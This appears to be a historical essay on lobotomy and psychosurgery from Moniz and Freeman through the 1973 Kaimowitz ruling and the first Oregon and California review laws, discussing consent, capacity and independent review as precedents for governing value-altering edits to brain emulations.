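# Government inquiries and regulation of psychosurgery as precedent for governing mind editing

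## Psychosurgery before regulation, 1935 to the late 1960s

Psychosurgery is brain surgery done mainly to change a person's emotions, thoughts or behaviour. Its best-known form, lobotomy (leucotomy to British and most European writers), cut connections of the frontal lobes. Surgeons performed it on tens of thousands of psychiatric patients between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s, usually without approval from anyone outside the hospital. From the 1970s governments investigated psychosurgery, banned it in some places, and elsewhere allowed it only with the patient's consent and an independent review.

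Legal definitions of psychosurgery have differed. In the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), a US National Commission started from Congress's definition, which covered surgery on diseased brain tissue only if its "sole" object was to change behaviour or emotion. The Commission replaced "sole" with "primary", which added operations meant to relieve, for example, both seizures and an emotional disorder, if the emotional purpose came first. It counted implanted electrodes as psychosurgery, which some later statutes do not, and excluded electroshock. It included pain surgery only if the operation dulled the patient's emotional response to pain rather than blocking the pain signal.

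### Moniz's operation

Egas Moniz, a professor of neurology in Lisbon, was already famous for a method of making the brain's arteries visible. *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*, a thesis by Robin, a psychiatrist at an English mental hospital, quotes Moniz's mechanical theory of mental illness from his 1936 monograph. Moniz thought that healthy people can have the same ideas as patients, but that the connections between their brain cells keep shifting, so no idea becomes stuck. In patients, he believed, some connections had become fixed, and a few dominant ideas absorbed the rest of mental life. He concluded that a cure required destroying the fixed connections, which he located particularly in the frontal lobes. He chose those lobes partly because he gave them a large role in mental life, and partly because surgeons had already operated there without much apparent damage to the patient's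 mind. He took the earlier operations as a guarantee that his own would do no harm even if it failed.

The Commission gave the usual account of what prompted Moniz, a 1935 report that removing frontal tissue had calmed monkeys and chimpanzees. Robin doubted this account. Moniz gave the animal work less than half a page and opened his monograph by arguing that animal studies could reveal very little about mental illness. He also said he had been considering such an operation for years, though a 1986 New York Review of Books review of Elliot Valenstein's history of psychosurgery notes that no written evidence supports this claim.

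Gout had crippled Moniz's hands, so his colleague Pedro Almeida Lima operated. Lima injected alcohol into the frontal lobes of the first seven patients, then changed to a narrow knife, the leucotome, which he pushed through holes in the skull. Within a couple of months Moniz was publishing results on twenty patients, reporting that seven had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged. The psychiatrist who had sent him four of the twenty refused to send any more. In 1937 Moniz called the operation "always safe" and, as *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* points out, cited no adverse events. When a patient seemed apathetic afterwards, he suggested that the apathy might have been there already, since these patients "were not very well known before", which would mean he could not tell what the operation had done to them.

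The knife cut white matter, the long fibres that join one part of the brain to another. *From lobotomy to connectomics* (González, Rumià and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a partial disconnection of the frontal cortex from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and from the limbic regions involved in emotion. According to Robin's anatomical account, the blade also severed fibres between different areas of cortex and tore small blood vessels, and the damage spread afterwards as tissue at the far end of the cut fibres degenerated. In the standard "blind" operations, surgeons could not see where or what they were cutting, so two patients recorded as having had the same operation could have quite different injuries.

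### Freeman, Watts and the numbers

Walter Freeman, a neurologist in Washington, read Moniz's reports in 1936 and recruited a neurosurgeon, James Watts. They performed the first American lobotomy on 14 September 1936 and had operated on twenty people by the end of the year. In 1946 Freeman took up a quicker Italian method, the transorbital lobotomy. He stunned the patient with electroshock, drove an ice pick above the eyeball through the bony roof of the socket, and swung it from side to side in the frontal lobe. This needed neither a surgeon nor an operating theatre. Watts objected, and the partnership broke up. *An obsession, a hobby or an expiation?* (Allen, 2019) reports that Freeman could do the operation in an office in 10 to 15 minutes, and that he once performed 228 in twelve days in West Virginia.

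The number of Americans who had a lobotomy is uncertain. The Commission estimated 40,000, most of them in the decade after 1945. A survey that Valenstein cites counted 10,706 up to August 1949. If both figures are right, surgeons performed nearly 30,000 more after that date, most of them in the few years before the operation went out of use. Otherwise, the survey missed a great many operations or the Commission's estimate is too high. González and colleagues give "up to 60,000" without saying which countries the figure covers. *Family influence and psychiatric care* (Baur, 2013) reports over 10,000 operations in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954. Scandinavian hospitals performed even more relative to population.

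Psychosurgery appealed to doctors because state hospitals were overcrowded, many veterans had come home from the Second World War with psychiatric illness, and little else worked. Moniz's Nobel Prize in 1949 added to its prestige. Joel Braslow, a psychiatrist and historian, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that control of behaviour had become paramount, and "any treatment that achieved that control was seen as therapeutic".

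### Who decided

The stated criteria for selecting patients were strict. *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) gives those then common in Britain: other treatments had failed, the patient had a negligible chance of improving unaided, and usually some emotional tension or social interest remained. Freeman and Watts had begun with similar limits in 1938. But by 1957 Freeman was warning that delaying the operation was dangerous, and he listed eczema, arthritis and ulcerative colitis among the conditions that had "yielded" to it.

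In practice the doctor and the family decided, and the patient had little say. Baur's study of the Devon mental hospitals, where psychosurgery began in 1943, shows that the medical superintendent chose the patients, including people who were "very difficult to nurse", and then asked relatives for consent. The superintendent also proposed asking relatives to help pay. Some relatives asked for the operation themselves after hearing of Moniz's Nobel Prize on the radio, and when the superintendent refused, some moved the patient to a hospital that would do it. Baur finds very little evidence that Devon's doctors used such treatments merely as instruments of social control, and a good deal of evidence that families hoped for a cure.

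Roman Tritz, an American veteran, was lobotomized against his will. He heard voices after flying 34 combat missions in World War II, and his parents agreed to the operation on the advice of doctors at a Veterans Affairs hospital. Orderlies pinned him down for it. "I never did want that lobotomy," he told a reporter at 90, in a story carried by the Associated Press (2014). He was one of roughly 2,000 veterans lobotomized during and after the war.

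Allen's mother, Gretchen, did agree. Freeman met her on a Friday in July 1950, diagnosed schizophrenia at once and operated the following Monday. By her daughter's account, she was running a household and caring for two children, and consented because she hoped to win back her husband, who had told her he did not want her. Her husband understood the operation no better than she did. He wrote to his parents, "One cannot expect an operation to change a person's whole personality." Ten years later, Freeman operated on Howard Dully, a twelve-year-old boy, on the authority of his father and a stepmother who, according to Allen, wanted him out of the way.

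Doctors sometimes refused to allow a lobotomy. When Gretchen entered an Iowa state hospital in 1951, Freeman recommended a second lobotomy and told her husband that the hospital would perform it. The superintendent, Max Witte, declined, and that ended the matter. If he had agreed, no rule would have required anyone else to review the case.

### Freeman's evidence

Freeman kept in touch with his patients for decades, by letter and in person, and in 1957 he published a follow-up of 3,000 of them, *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*. He reported that five to ten years after a prefrontal lobotomy, about 70% of the patients with schizophrenia, 80% of those with mood disorders and 90% of those he classed as psychoneurotic were functioning outside hospital. He compared prefrontal with transorbital operations, private with state-hospital patients, and one diagnosis with another, but he did not compare any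 of these patients with similar people who had never had the operation.

Without that comparison the percentages cannot show a benefit, because many patients left hospital anyway. *Mental health outcomes before psychotropic medications* cites a study in which 72.5% of people first admitted with schizophrenia between 1943 and 1952 left within ten years, which is about Freeman's figure. The match proves little by itself, because first admissions include many people who recover quickly, while lobotomy candidates were mostly people who had not. Freeman's patients may have done better or worse than they would have without surgery. His own data suggest that much depended on things other than the surgery. The proportion living outside hospital was twice as high among private patients as among state-hospital patients, and hospitals that chose patients with release in mind discharged far more of them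 than hospitals that used lobotomy to control disturbed behaviour.

The study also could not settle the question of harm. A person who had become dull and compliant enough to live at home counted as a good result, and Freeman was judging his own work. He regarded Gretchen as one of his successes after he visited her in 1959 and found her looking happy. But she had spent much of two years in the Iowa hospital between her operation and his visit, and her daughter credits the staff there with her recovery.

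Other researchers tried to fix this problem. Robin matched 198 leucotomy patients at Runwell Hospital with 198 who had not had the operation, pairing them by sex, age on admission and length of stay. In Canada, McKenzie and Kaczanowski published a five-year controlled study in 1964. Patients who had the operation left hospital at about the same rate as those who had not, and the investigators concluded that leucotomy produced no more remissions than would have occurred without it, according to Todkill (1999). A later review, *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)* (1995), describes the results of long-term controlled studies as mixed and those of short-term ones as more favourable, so some patients may have benefited. The Canadian result came 28 years after the first American lobotomy, when most of the operations had already been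 done.

### What the operation did to people

Early reports found almost no harm. One British author wrote in 1943 that no patient in a series of fifty was worse after the operation, although Robin notes that two had died of it. Robin cites official figures of 180 deaths in England and Wales between 1947 and 1952, or about 2% of operations. Epilepsy was more common and took time to appear. In one series, 7.8% of patients had developed it at six months and 12.3% at two years, so anyone reporting after a few weeks, as Moniz did, would have missed most of it.

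Lobotomy became notorious for changing patients' personalities. Strom-Olsen, who worked at Robin's hospital, listed changes including selfishness, apathy, childishness, tactlessness, laziness, reduced affection and loss of the sense of responsibility. According to PBS's *The forgotten lobotomies on World War II vets*, doctors reported that the operation left veterans like "overgrown children". One observer quoted by Baur thought that even in milder cases every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality".

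These effects are hard to separate from the intended one. Britain's Board of Control, which oversaw mental hospitals, described the purpose in 1947 as breaking the connection between the patient's thoughts and emotions. If that worked, the patient stopped being tormented by certain thoughts, but might also stop caring about other things. Robin also cites Rylander, who wrote in 1947 that patients could seem quite normal on examination and yet react to situations differently than before. Rylander reported that when patients were asked whether anything unpleasant had changed in them, they always said no. A patient's contentment afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the operation did no damage, because the surgery may have removed the ability to notice the loss or to mind it.

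### Decline, and smaller operations

Drugs ended the lobotomy era more than law did, although the Soviet Union had banned the operation in 1950. Chlorpromazine, sold in the United States as Thorazine from 1954, calmed agitated patients without surgery. *Psychosis Without Meaning* (Braslow, 2021) describes a California patient, Esther Erving, whose doctors turned to a transorbital lobotomy after more than a hundred electroshock treatments had failed to stop her attacks on other people. The lobotomy failed too, and they were considering a more extensive one when they tried Thorazine in 1955. The drug helped only partly, but they dropped the plan to operate. California's state hospitals abruptly stopped performing lobotomies once they had the drug. The Commission also attributes the national decline to reports of side effects. Freeman continued to perform lobotomies until 1967.

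Meanwhile, some surgeons had been looking for narrower targets. In the late 1940s they removed or undercut selected patches of frontal cortex, though Scoville, who developed one of these techniques, concluded in 1951 that results differed little whichever area he operated on. Surgeons gained precision with the stereotactic frame, which is fixed to the patient's head and lets them use coordinates to guide a probe to a point deep in the brain. By the 1960s, better maps of the regions that regulate emotion had encouraged the belief that a very small lesion could relieve severe symptoms at little risk. The table compares the main operations. All but the last are ablative, meaning they permanently destroy tissue.

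| Operation | What the surgeon targets | Main uses, tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal lobotomy | Frontal white matter, through holes in the skull | Nearly every psychiatric diagnosis |
| Transorbital lobotomy | Frontal white matter, through the eye sockets | The same, including early illness |
| Cingulotomy | A small part of the cingulate region | Depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, persistent pain |
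| Capsulotomy | Fibres between the thalamus and prefrontal areas | Severe anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder |
| Amygdalotomy | The amygdala, which is central to fear and threat detection | Aggression |
| Deep brain stimulation | A chosen region, through implanted electrodes that doctors can adjust or switch off | Obsessive-compulsive disorder, from 1999 |

These operations were far fewer than the 40,000 earlier lobotomies, but they, rather than the lobotomies, led to regulation in the United States. By the time Congress created the Commission in 1974, scholars had written a great deal about the ethics of psychosurgery, but the Commission remarked that they knew little about who was receiving it or how well it worked.

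### Consent, capacity and review

The laws that followed rest on four ideas. Informed consent is agreement by a person who is able to decide, knows the relevant facts and is free to refuse. Gretchen's agreement barely met this standard, if at all, because she feared losing her husband and nobody had told the family that her personality might change. Capacity is the ability to understand and weigh a particular decision. It is assessed for each decision rather than inferred from a diagnosis, so a person with a severe mental illness may have it, and a person who manages every other part of life may lack it for this one choice.

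Substitute consent is consent that a guardian, relative or court gives for someone else, as Dully's father did. It allows treatment for people who cannot decide for themselves, but whoever decides may gain from the treatment. In the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report, the Commission recorded the concern that treatment might benefit the caretaker or society instead of the patient. Independent review addresses this concern by requiring people outside the treating team, such as appointed doctors, a board or a court, to approve the particular operation, a check that Witte's refusal provided only by chance.

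Some also doubted whether anyone can validly consent to a permanent change in the organ that most people take to be the seat of the self. Peter Breggin, a psychiatrist who campaigned against psychosurgery, called such operations a kind of mutilation that the common law generally forbids. The philosopher Robert Neville replied that psychoanalysis goes deeper into a person's character and that drugs affect far more people. He conceded that surgery seems more drastic because it is more direct, and that its results vary more and cannot be undone.

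### The same question for software

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would copy a brain's structure and run it as software. If an emulation has a mind, it is an emulated person. A value-altering edit is a direct change to an emulation that is meant to change, or foreseeably changes, what that person cares about. Who, if anyone, may authorize such an edit, and under what conditions?

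## Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health, 1973

*Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973) was the first American court case on psychosurgery. Three trial judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court in Detroit held that a psychiatric patient whom the state detains against his will cannot validly consent to experimental psychosurgery, even if he has asked for it.

The proposed operation was an amygdalotomy, meant to make a violent man less violent. Interest in such operations had grown with the American riots of the late 1960s. In 1967 the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin wrote to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* asking why most slum dwellers had not rioted, and suggested that brain dysfunction might set apart those who had. *Psychosurgery for Political Purposes* (Breggin, 1975) describes how the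 group then asked Congress directly for money and obtained a $500,000 federal contract. Breggin testified at the Detroit trial and opposed all such surgery, so his reading of their motives is partisan, but he quotes the letter at length.

### The patient and the study

The court called the patient John Doe, though his name, Louis Smith, came out during the proceedings. In January 1955, when he was 18, a county court committed him to Ionia State Hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and then raping a student nurse at another state hospital, where he was a patient, but under the law of the time the commitment replaced a trial. Michigan repealed that law in 1968 but kept holding him under another. By late 1972 he had been at Ionia for more than 17 years.

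That year Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, doctors at the Lafayette Clinic, a state psychiatric hospital in Detroit, proposed a study of "uncontrollable aggression". They planned to recruit 24 men whom the state held as sexual psychopaths, perform amygdalotomies on some, and give the others cyproterone acetate, a drug that suppresses male hormones. The state legislature funded the study. Surgeons would first place fine wires deep in the brain to look for abnormal electrical activity, and would destroy tissue only if they found such activity. The researchers found only one suitable candidate for surgery in the state system. They decided to go ahead with him, although a single patient could not show how surgery compared with the drug.

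Even Doe was a doubtful choice. The study's criteria called for several attacks of severe aggression, but Slovenko reports in *Psychosurgery* that Doe had no violent outbursts during his years of confinement. Doe's lawyers argued that his eligibility rested on one act eighteen years earlier, a somewhat abnormal brain-wave recording, and his reports of "undesirable emotional surges". Andrew Watson, a psychiatrist who read Doe's whole history, testified that it would be hard to find one episode of uncontrollable anger in it.

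Rodin also had reason to doubt the surgery. In August 1972 he visited Mark in Boston and described the plan. According to Rodin's memorandum, Mark became "extremely concerned" and told him he had no ethical right to perform amygdalotomies on people without epilepsy. Rodin retorted that Mark's book, *Violence and the Brain*, had misled him. According to Breggin, Rodin also found that all four patients described in the book had needed long-term custodial care after their operations. Doe signed the consent form eleven weeks after Rodin wrote the memorandum.

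The form warned Doe that electrical stimulation might make him want to commit a violent or sexual act, and promised that staff would try to have enough people present to control him. It listed the risks of infection, bleeding, paralysis, difficulty with speech and thinking, and death. It did not mention apathy, memory loss or flattened emotion, all of which the judges later counted among the effects of psychosurgery. Doe's parents also signed, but testified that they had agreed only to the electrodes.

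Rodin set up two committees of three people each. A scientific committee approved the study, and a human rights committee approved Doe's consent. The members of the human rights committee were a Catholic monsignor, an accountant and Slovenko, who taught law and psychiatry. The clinic scheduled the electrode implantation for about 15 January 1973.

Early that month Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal services lawyer and member of the Medical Committee for Human Rights, an activist group, heard about the plan. He took it to the *Detroit Free Press*, which ran the headline "Surgery May Cure — Or Kill — Rapist", and then sued without having met Doe. Amid the publicity the state's director of mental health, Gordon Yudashkin, withdrew the money and his approval. The court appointed two law professors, Robert Burt and Francis Allen, to represent Doe. On 23 March the judges held Doe's detention unconstitutional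 and, after hearing him and Watson testify, ordered his release. They then decided whether anyone in Doe's position could have consented to the surgery.

### Competence, knowledge and voluntariness

The judges ruled that neither a patient nor his guardian could consent to an experimental operation, even assuming that established treatments had failed, that the patient had a demonstrable physical abnormality of the brain, and that his behaviour either tormented him or made it impossible for him to live safely with others. Drawing on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that an American tribunal set out when it tried Nazi doctors, they required consent to be competent, knowing and voluntary. They found each element too uncertain to support so invasive a procedure.

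The Wayne County Circuit Court defined competence as the ability to understand rationally the procedure, its risks and other relevant information. Doe seems to have met that definition. The study required an IQ of at least 80 and full comprehension of the surgery, and nobody showed that he had misunderstood anything. The judges nonetheless held that confinement "diminishes the capacity to consent", because staff make most of a patient's decisions for him and he loses the habit of making his own. Doe testified that it was extraordinary for Yudashkin to have asked his opinion about the operation at all. Gold, in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a comment in a New York University law journal, objected that the judges were describing pressure on a choice, and he was right by the court's own definition, since such pressure bears on whether a choice is voluntary rather than on whether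 the patient is competent.

The judges also ruled out substitute consent, holding that a guardian cannot agree to what the patient could not legally agree to himself. Gold thought this ruling was sound, though poorly explained, because the opposite rule would have let researchers use incompetent patients in experiments where they could not use competent ones.

The judges held that so little was known about the surgery that knowledgeable consent was "literally impossible". They had heard testimony that nobody had ever put depth electrodes into a person who did not have epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or another major neurological disorder. They had also heard that after Mark's group destroyed the amygdala on one side in three patients, the objectionable behaviour stopped for six to nine months and then came back.

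If nobody knew enough to inform Doe, nobody knew enough to inform a volunteer who was free either, yet the judges said they were not banning the operation for everyone. Gold resolved this inconsistency with an argument from the briefs of Doe's lawyers and of the American Orthopsychiatric Association, which had joined the case to oppose the surgery. The lawyers and the association argued that the operation was at the limit of what the law allows as an experiment and that detained patients' consent was at the limit of what it accepts as voluntary, so the law should not allow the two in combination. That argument is better than the court's, and it makes the result depend on how risky and uncertain the particular operation is.

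The decision rested mainly on the finding about voluntariness. A detained patient with no release date wants above all to get out, and the people proposing the surgery may decide whether he does. They also control small comforts, and Doe testified about how much it had mattered to be allowed a lamp in his room or a picnic in the grounds with his family. Watson, asked to compare this with the pressure on patients in an open hospital, saw "an enormous difference". He called it a "pressure to accede" rather than "coercion", because "coercion" implied intent. Mark, a leading psychosurgeon, had written that surgeons should not operate even on prisoners with epilepsy, because truly informed consent was too hard to obtain from them. The same reasoning would apply to anyone whose liberty and daily conditions depend on whoever proposes the change, including an emulated person whose operator wants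 to edit them.

Lawyers for the two doctors answered that a competent physician can get almost any patient to agree to almost anything, so the court should look at what this doctor told this patient and not rule out consent by a whole class of people. The judges replied that if free patients are so easily led, detained ones must be more so. The defendants also argued that patients could refuse, pointing to a letter in which 13 other Ionia patients said they did not want the surgery. The letter is weak evidence because the 13 men wrote it to Kaimowitz after he had sued, and the judges saw nothing to show that any doctor had ever asked them to consent.

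In a survey Gold cites, 66% of prisoners were willing to take part in malaria research, compared with 7.5% of firemen and policemen and none of the professionals. The gap gives some idea of how much confinement can matter, but boredom and the need for money explain some of it, so it does not measure coercion alone. Voluntary patients might also agree in order to stay on good terms with the staff, since most states let hospitals apply to detain a patient who had come in voluntarily.

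### Freedom of thought and privacy of mind

The finding on consent settled the case, but the judges added two constitutional grounds. They reasoned that the First Amendment must protect the power to form ideas, because free speech would mean little without it. Experimental psychosurgery can dull emotion, deaden memory and limit that power, so the state needs a compelling interest to perform it on people it detains, and Michigan had shown none. For the second ground, privacy, the judges relied on Supreme Court decisions that protected contraception, abortion and the possession of obscene material at home. They argued that if privacy covers those, it must also cover a person's mental processes, which matter more.

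Both arguments were new. Gold considered the privacy argument weaker because the earlier cases had limited the state's power to forbid private acts and did not involve physical intrusion into a person. Any unwanted touching is already a battery under tort law, and the judges did not explain what privacy added.

*The Devil's Advocate* (1974), an unsigned column in a journal of psychiatry and law, asked where a right to generate ideas would end, since drugs, psychotherapy, advertising, religion and schooling also interfere with mental processes. Gold offered three differences between surgery and these other influences. Surgery changes a person at once and extensively, while persuasion is gradual and partial. Surgery also physically enters the brain. Finally, a stubborn person can resist a teacher or a therapist, but a patient under anaesthetic cannot resist surgery. These differences clearly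 separate surgery from schooling, but less clearly from a powerful drug that staff give by force, so they do not fully resolve the column's concern.

Freedom of thought might also count in favour of an operation. Gold imagines a patient whose frequent violent episodes keep him on a back ward. If destroying a small piece of brain reliably ended the episodes, he might leave the hospital, live a fuller life and think more freely. Forbidding the surgery would then leave him with less of what the First Amendment protects. The judges did not address this possibility because, on the evidence before them, the surgery offered no such prospect.

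It is also unclear why the constitutional rule should protect only detained patients, since an operation that damages thinking would do so in anyone. Gold's answer was that the violation came from the lack of valid consent. One sentence in the opinion suggests otherwise, but this reading makes the rest consistent, because the judges expressly declined to decide whether psychosurgery was illegal when the patient had validly consented. On this reading, a right to mental freedom protects people from changes they have not validly agreed to, but leaves them free to choose a change.

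Gold also set three conditions for justifying an operation without consent. There must be a well-grounded prediction that the patient would otherwise be very dangerous. The operation must remove the dangerousness and nothing else. Finally, there must be no alternative that better protects the patient's rights, and continued detention might be such an alternative. Gold thought the state would find these conditions extremely difficult to meet.

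Burt and Allen had proposed a different constitutional ground. In the part of their brief published in *Experimental Neurosurgery* (Burt and Allen, 1973), they argued that psychosurgery compelled by the state would be cruel and unusual punishment, and that the state's compulsion taints any apparent consent from a person it detains. The judges did not decide the punishment question.

### The limits of the ruling

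The holding covers experimental psychosurgery on involuntarily detained psychiatric patients. The judges based it on the medical knowledge of 1973, and said that such patients might be able to consent, with suitable review, if the operation became an accepted procedure. They also held that a detained patient could already consent to accepted brain surgery, such as the removal of a tumour.

The result therefore depends heavily on the word "accepted". *The Devil's Advocate* joked that the judges had replaced lobotomy with "labelectomy", since the result depended on which labels a court attached to the patient and the procedure. Gold pointed out that an operation becomes accepted only after somebody has tried it on people, and that the people with repeated violent attacks are mostly in institutions. Gold preferred to ask whether researchers in the field would judge the operation reasonable on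 the existing evidence, and thought that the Detroit proposal failed that test as well. Evidence is a better test than custom, because Freeman's lobotomies were widely accepted when the evidence for them was very poor.

### Doe's change of mind

On 12 January 1973, three days before the planned implantation, Slovenko questioned Doe for the human rights committee. When asked whether he would seek psychosurgery if he were not confined, Doe answered, "Yes, if after testing this showed it would be of help." When asked whether it was a way to obtain his release, he said no, but that it would be "a step". Students who had met him in Slovenko's seminar a few weeks earlier disagreed about his motives. Some thought he wanted to get out. Others thought he wanted to atone for the killing, or that he trusted the doctors because nobody else had taken an interest in him for nearly 18 years.

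After the judges held his detention unconstitutional, Doe withdrew his consent. He said nobody had pressed him to agree, but he had agreed to show he was cooperative and improve his chances of release. He also said he had since read articles and a book about psychosurgery and better understood some of the risks.

The judges invited readers to compare this with his January answers, as proof of what confinement does to consent. The comparison is weaker evidence than they suggested, because he now expected to be free and also knew more, and it is impossible to tell which mattered more to him. The date of his withdrawal is also uncertain. The opinion places it after his release, but Luxenberg's *The Brain on Trial*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that he told the court of it on 27 March, four days after the ruling on his detention. If so, he may have been speaking to judges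 who had not yet decided to let him go, and he could have been telling them what they wanted to hear, as Yudashkin testified that patients do with doctors.

Still, either explanation counts against the validity of the consent Doe signed in October 1972. If he signed because he hoped to be released, he did not consent freely, and if a few articles and a book were enough to change his mind, the clinic had not told him what he needed to know. Doe said at the trial that he had already "settled down quite a bit" since leaving Ionia.

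The two committees had caught none of this. Rodin had created both, and according to the opinion, their task was to judge the worth of the study and the validity of the consent. Nobody was responsible for asking whether Michigan could lawfully keep holding Doe, though his wish to leave was tied to his agreement. The scientific committee approved a comparison that never had enough patients. The human rights committee asked about release and heard that surgery would be a step towards it, but the operation remained on the schedule until an outside lawyer and a newspaper stopped it.

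Vaux (1975), in *Look What They've Done to My Brain Ma*, called the human review committee a "sham" and said an ill-informed accountant made the final decision. The court's opinion records only that the committee approved, so the remark about the accountant may be unfair. Vaux, who taught ethics at a medical college, wanted research projects to pay for knowledgeable advocates for their subjects. He cited Leon Kass's proposal to set aside 1% of publicly funded biomedical research budgets for protecting subjects. Someone other than the researcher would still need to appoint and dismiss advocates paid from the research budget.

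### Should confined people have the choice?

Vaux nevertheless disliked the idea of barring confined people from experiments. Volunteering for a risk that may help others is one of the few good acts open to a prisoner, and Vaux thought that no one should lose that chance because of where they live. Some prisoners agreed. At one Pennsylvania prison, 96 of 175 inmates protested when the state banned research on them. Samuel Shuman, a professor of law and psychiatry at Wayne State University, made the objection more combatively. According to Bromberg's review of Shuman's *Psychosurgery and the Medical Control of Violence* (1977), he argued that "committed people deserve every opportunity for improvement" and that judges without scientific training should not block a treatment because it does not impress them.

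One reply is that the ruling took away very little. It left accepted surgery available, and witnesses at the trial thought researchers might find enough volunteers outside institutions. All the witnesses agreed that psychosurgery at the time gave no assurance that a dangerously violent person could return to the community. A patient who chose it to get out would have risked permanent harm for a release the operation could not guarantee. Doe got out without surgery once somebody questioned his detention.

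That reply does not help a detained patient who is in real torment, understands the risks and would want the operation even if he were free. A blanket ban denies him that choice. Judging each patient individually, as the doctors' lawyers proposed, is fairer to him if the reviewers can tell him apart from a patient like Doe, but the reviewers in Detroit could not. Vaux, though sympathetic to volunteers, concluded that the court had probably reached the correct result in Doe's case. Another panel might do better, but the failure in Detroit is a good reason not to let the investigator choose the panel.

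### A trial court's ruling

By July 1973 the study had been abandoned and its only subject had withdrawn and been released, so the Department of Mental Health argued that nothing remained to decide. The judges relied on a Supreme Court rule that a defendant cannot end a case merely by stopping the disputed conduct, since he could resume it after the case was dismissed. A higher Michigan court refused to halt the proceedings. The judges had some reason to worry, because according to Slovenko the clinic had a substitute proposal for psychosurgery on people with epilepsy and intellectual disabilities. But Yudashkin had testified that he would hesitate to consider anything similar again.

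Even if the case was not moot, its abstractness was a problem. Slovenko thought the three weeks of testimony sounded like a seminar. The clinic had not contested Kaimowitz's right to sue, because it wanted the court to set standards that would protect researchers from ridicule and lawsuits. *The Devil's Advocate* added that courts should avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on another ground, and here the ordinary law of consent was enough. That criticism is persuasive, but it does not undermine the finding on consent.

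As a trial court decision, *Kaimowitz* could persuade other courts but did not bind them. It also departed from precedent. The doctors' lawyers had told the court that no common law court had ever prohibited a therapeutic intervention for a general category of cases. But the National Institute of Mental Health said in 1974 that it was in "full and complete accord" with the result, and Gold pointed out that the constitutional grounds gave later plaintiffs a way to challenge state laws in federal court.

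In 1975 the Duquesne Law Review published articles on the case by Kaimowitz, Breggin, Vaux and Yale David Koskoff, who called the ruling "A Short Term Legal Restraint Contrary to the Long Term Public Good" in his title. California's Court of Appeal addressed consent to psychosurgery in *Aden v. Younger* in 1976, and in 1977 the National Commission declined to adopt the Detroit court's categorical bar on psychosurgery for detained patients.

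## Oregon, California and the first review laws, 1973 to 1976

The Detroit case came during a national alarm about psychosurgery. Peter Breggin did much to start it with articles warning of the "return of the lobotomy", and in February 1972 Representative Cornelius Gallagher read Breggin's attack into the Congressional Record. A year later the Washington Post reported that three California prisoners had undergone brain surgery, and Ebony magazine warned its Black readers about operations to control behaviour. The film *A Clockwork Orange* and Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man* made such control easy to picture. *The Surgical Elimination of Violence?* (Casey, 2015) describes how civil libertarians, civil rights activists, opponents of psychiatry and some members of Congress accused psychosurgeons and the National Institute of Mental Health of trying to suppress dissent.

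Some of these claims went beyond the evidence. The psychiatrist Heinz Lehmann, in *Perspectives in Psychosurgery*, complained that Breggin had hinted, without support, that one surgeon chose patients by race. The National Commission later found that very few psychosurgery patients were Black and that none were prisoners apart from the three in California. Frank Ervin, who had co-written the 1967 letter about riots, argued that a government wanting to control a population would use drugs, since surgery needs elaborate equipment and is hard to do in secret. Ervin had an interest in saying so, but his argument is sound for whole populations. It doesn't apply to prisoners or detained patients, because an institution can operate on them one at a time.

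Newer techniques added to the unease. Mearns (1975), in *Law and the Physical Control of the Mind*, describes the stimoceiver, a small radio device connected to electrodes in the brain. Mark and Ervin used one on Julia, a 21-year-old with epilepsy who had stabbed two people, and stimulated her brain from more than 100 feet away while she moved around her room. Mearns pointed out that researchers could now stimulate a subject's brain without the subject's knowledge.

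In September 1973 Senator Beall proposed a two-year moratorium on psychosurgery in facilities that received federal money. The Senate dropped the proposal, saying Congress knew too little to justify a halt, and Congress ordered a study instead. In February 1974 the Justice Department stopped funding research that might have led to more operations on prisoners. Oregon had already passed its review law by then.

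### Oregon's board

Oregon's 1973 law, passed shortly before the Detroit ruling, was the first comprehensive American statute on psychosurgery. It allowed an operation only if a Psychosurgery Review Board had approved it for that patient. The governor appointed the board's nine members, who included doctors, psychologists, brain scientists and laypeople.

Under the procedure described in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report, a doctor first had to file a petition stating that the patient or a legal guardian had consented, that the operation had "legitimate clinical value", and that the patient needed it. The board then held a hearing on consent. It had to tell the patient and any guardian that they could bring a lawyer, and those who could not afford one could ask for an appointed one. The board had to decide whether the consent was voluntary and informed, and whether the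 person who gave it still consented. If the patient seemed unable to consent and had no guardian, the board had to request one.

The board considered the operation itself only if the consent was adequate. It had to find that the operation had clinical merit and suited the patient. Doctors had to have tried every conventional therapy and every other workable alternative, the patient had to meet the selection criteria, and the surgery had to offer some hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. The board could consult outside experts, make site visits and carry out its own diagnostic evaluation. If it approved the operation, it was entitled to a written report of the outcome.

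A board with these powers, and a lawyer at the hearing, might have caught what Ernst Rodin's two committees missed in Detroit. But Oregon's law did not exclude detained patients, so the board would still have had to judge how much a patient's consent was due to the hope of release.

Oregon also accepted a guardian's consent, so a family could still choose surgery for a relative, as Howard Dully's family had when Walter Freeman operated on him. The board now had to agree as well. Consent by relatives was still being disputed in 1976, when a lawsuit was under way over a prefrontal lobotomy that a surgeon had performed with the consent of the patient's uncle.

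### California's three doctors

California's legislature passed its own law, AB 4481, in September 1974. Zwerdling (1975), in *Informed Consent and the Mental Patient*, explains that the law replaced the word "lobotomy" in the state's mental health code with the broader "psychosurgery" and gave mental patients an absolute right to refuse such surgery. The law also covered electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. Until then, a mental hospital's director could order ECT over a patient's objection by showing good cause.

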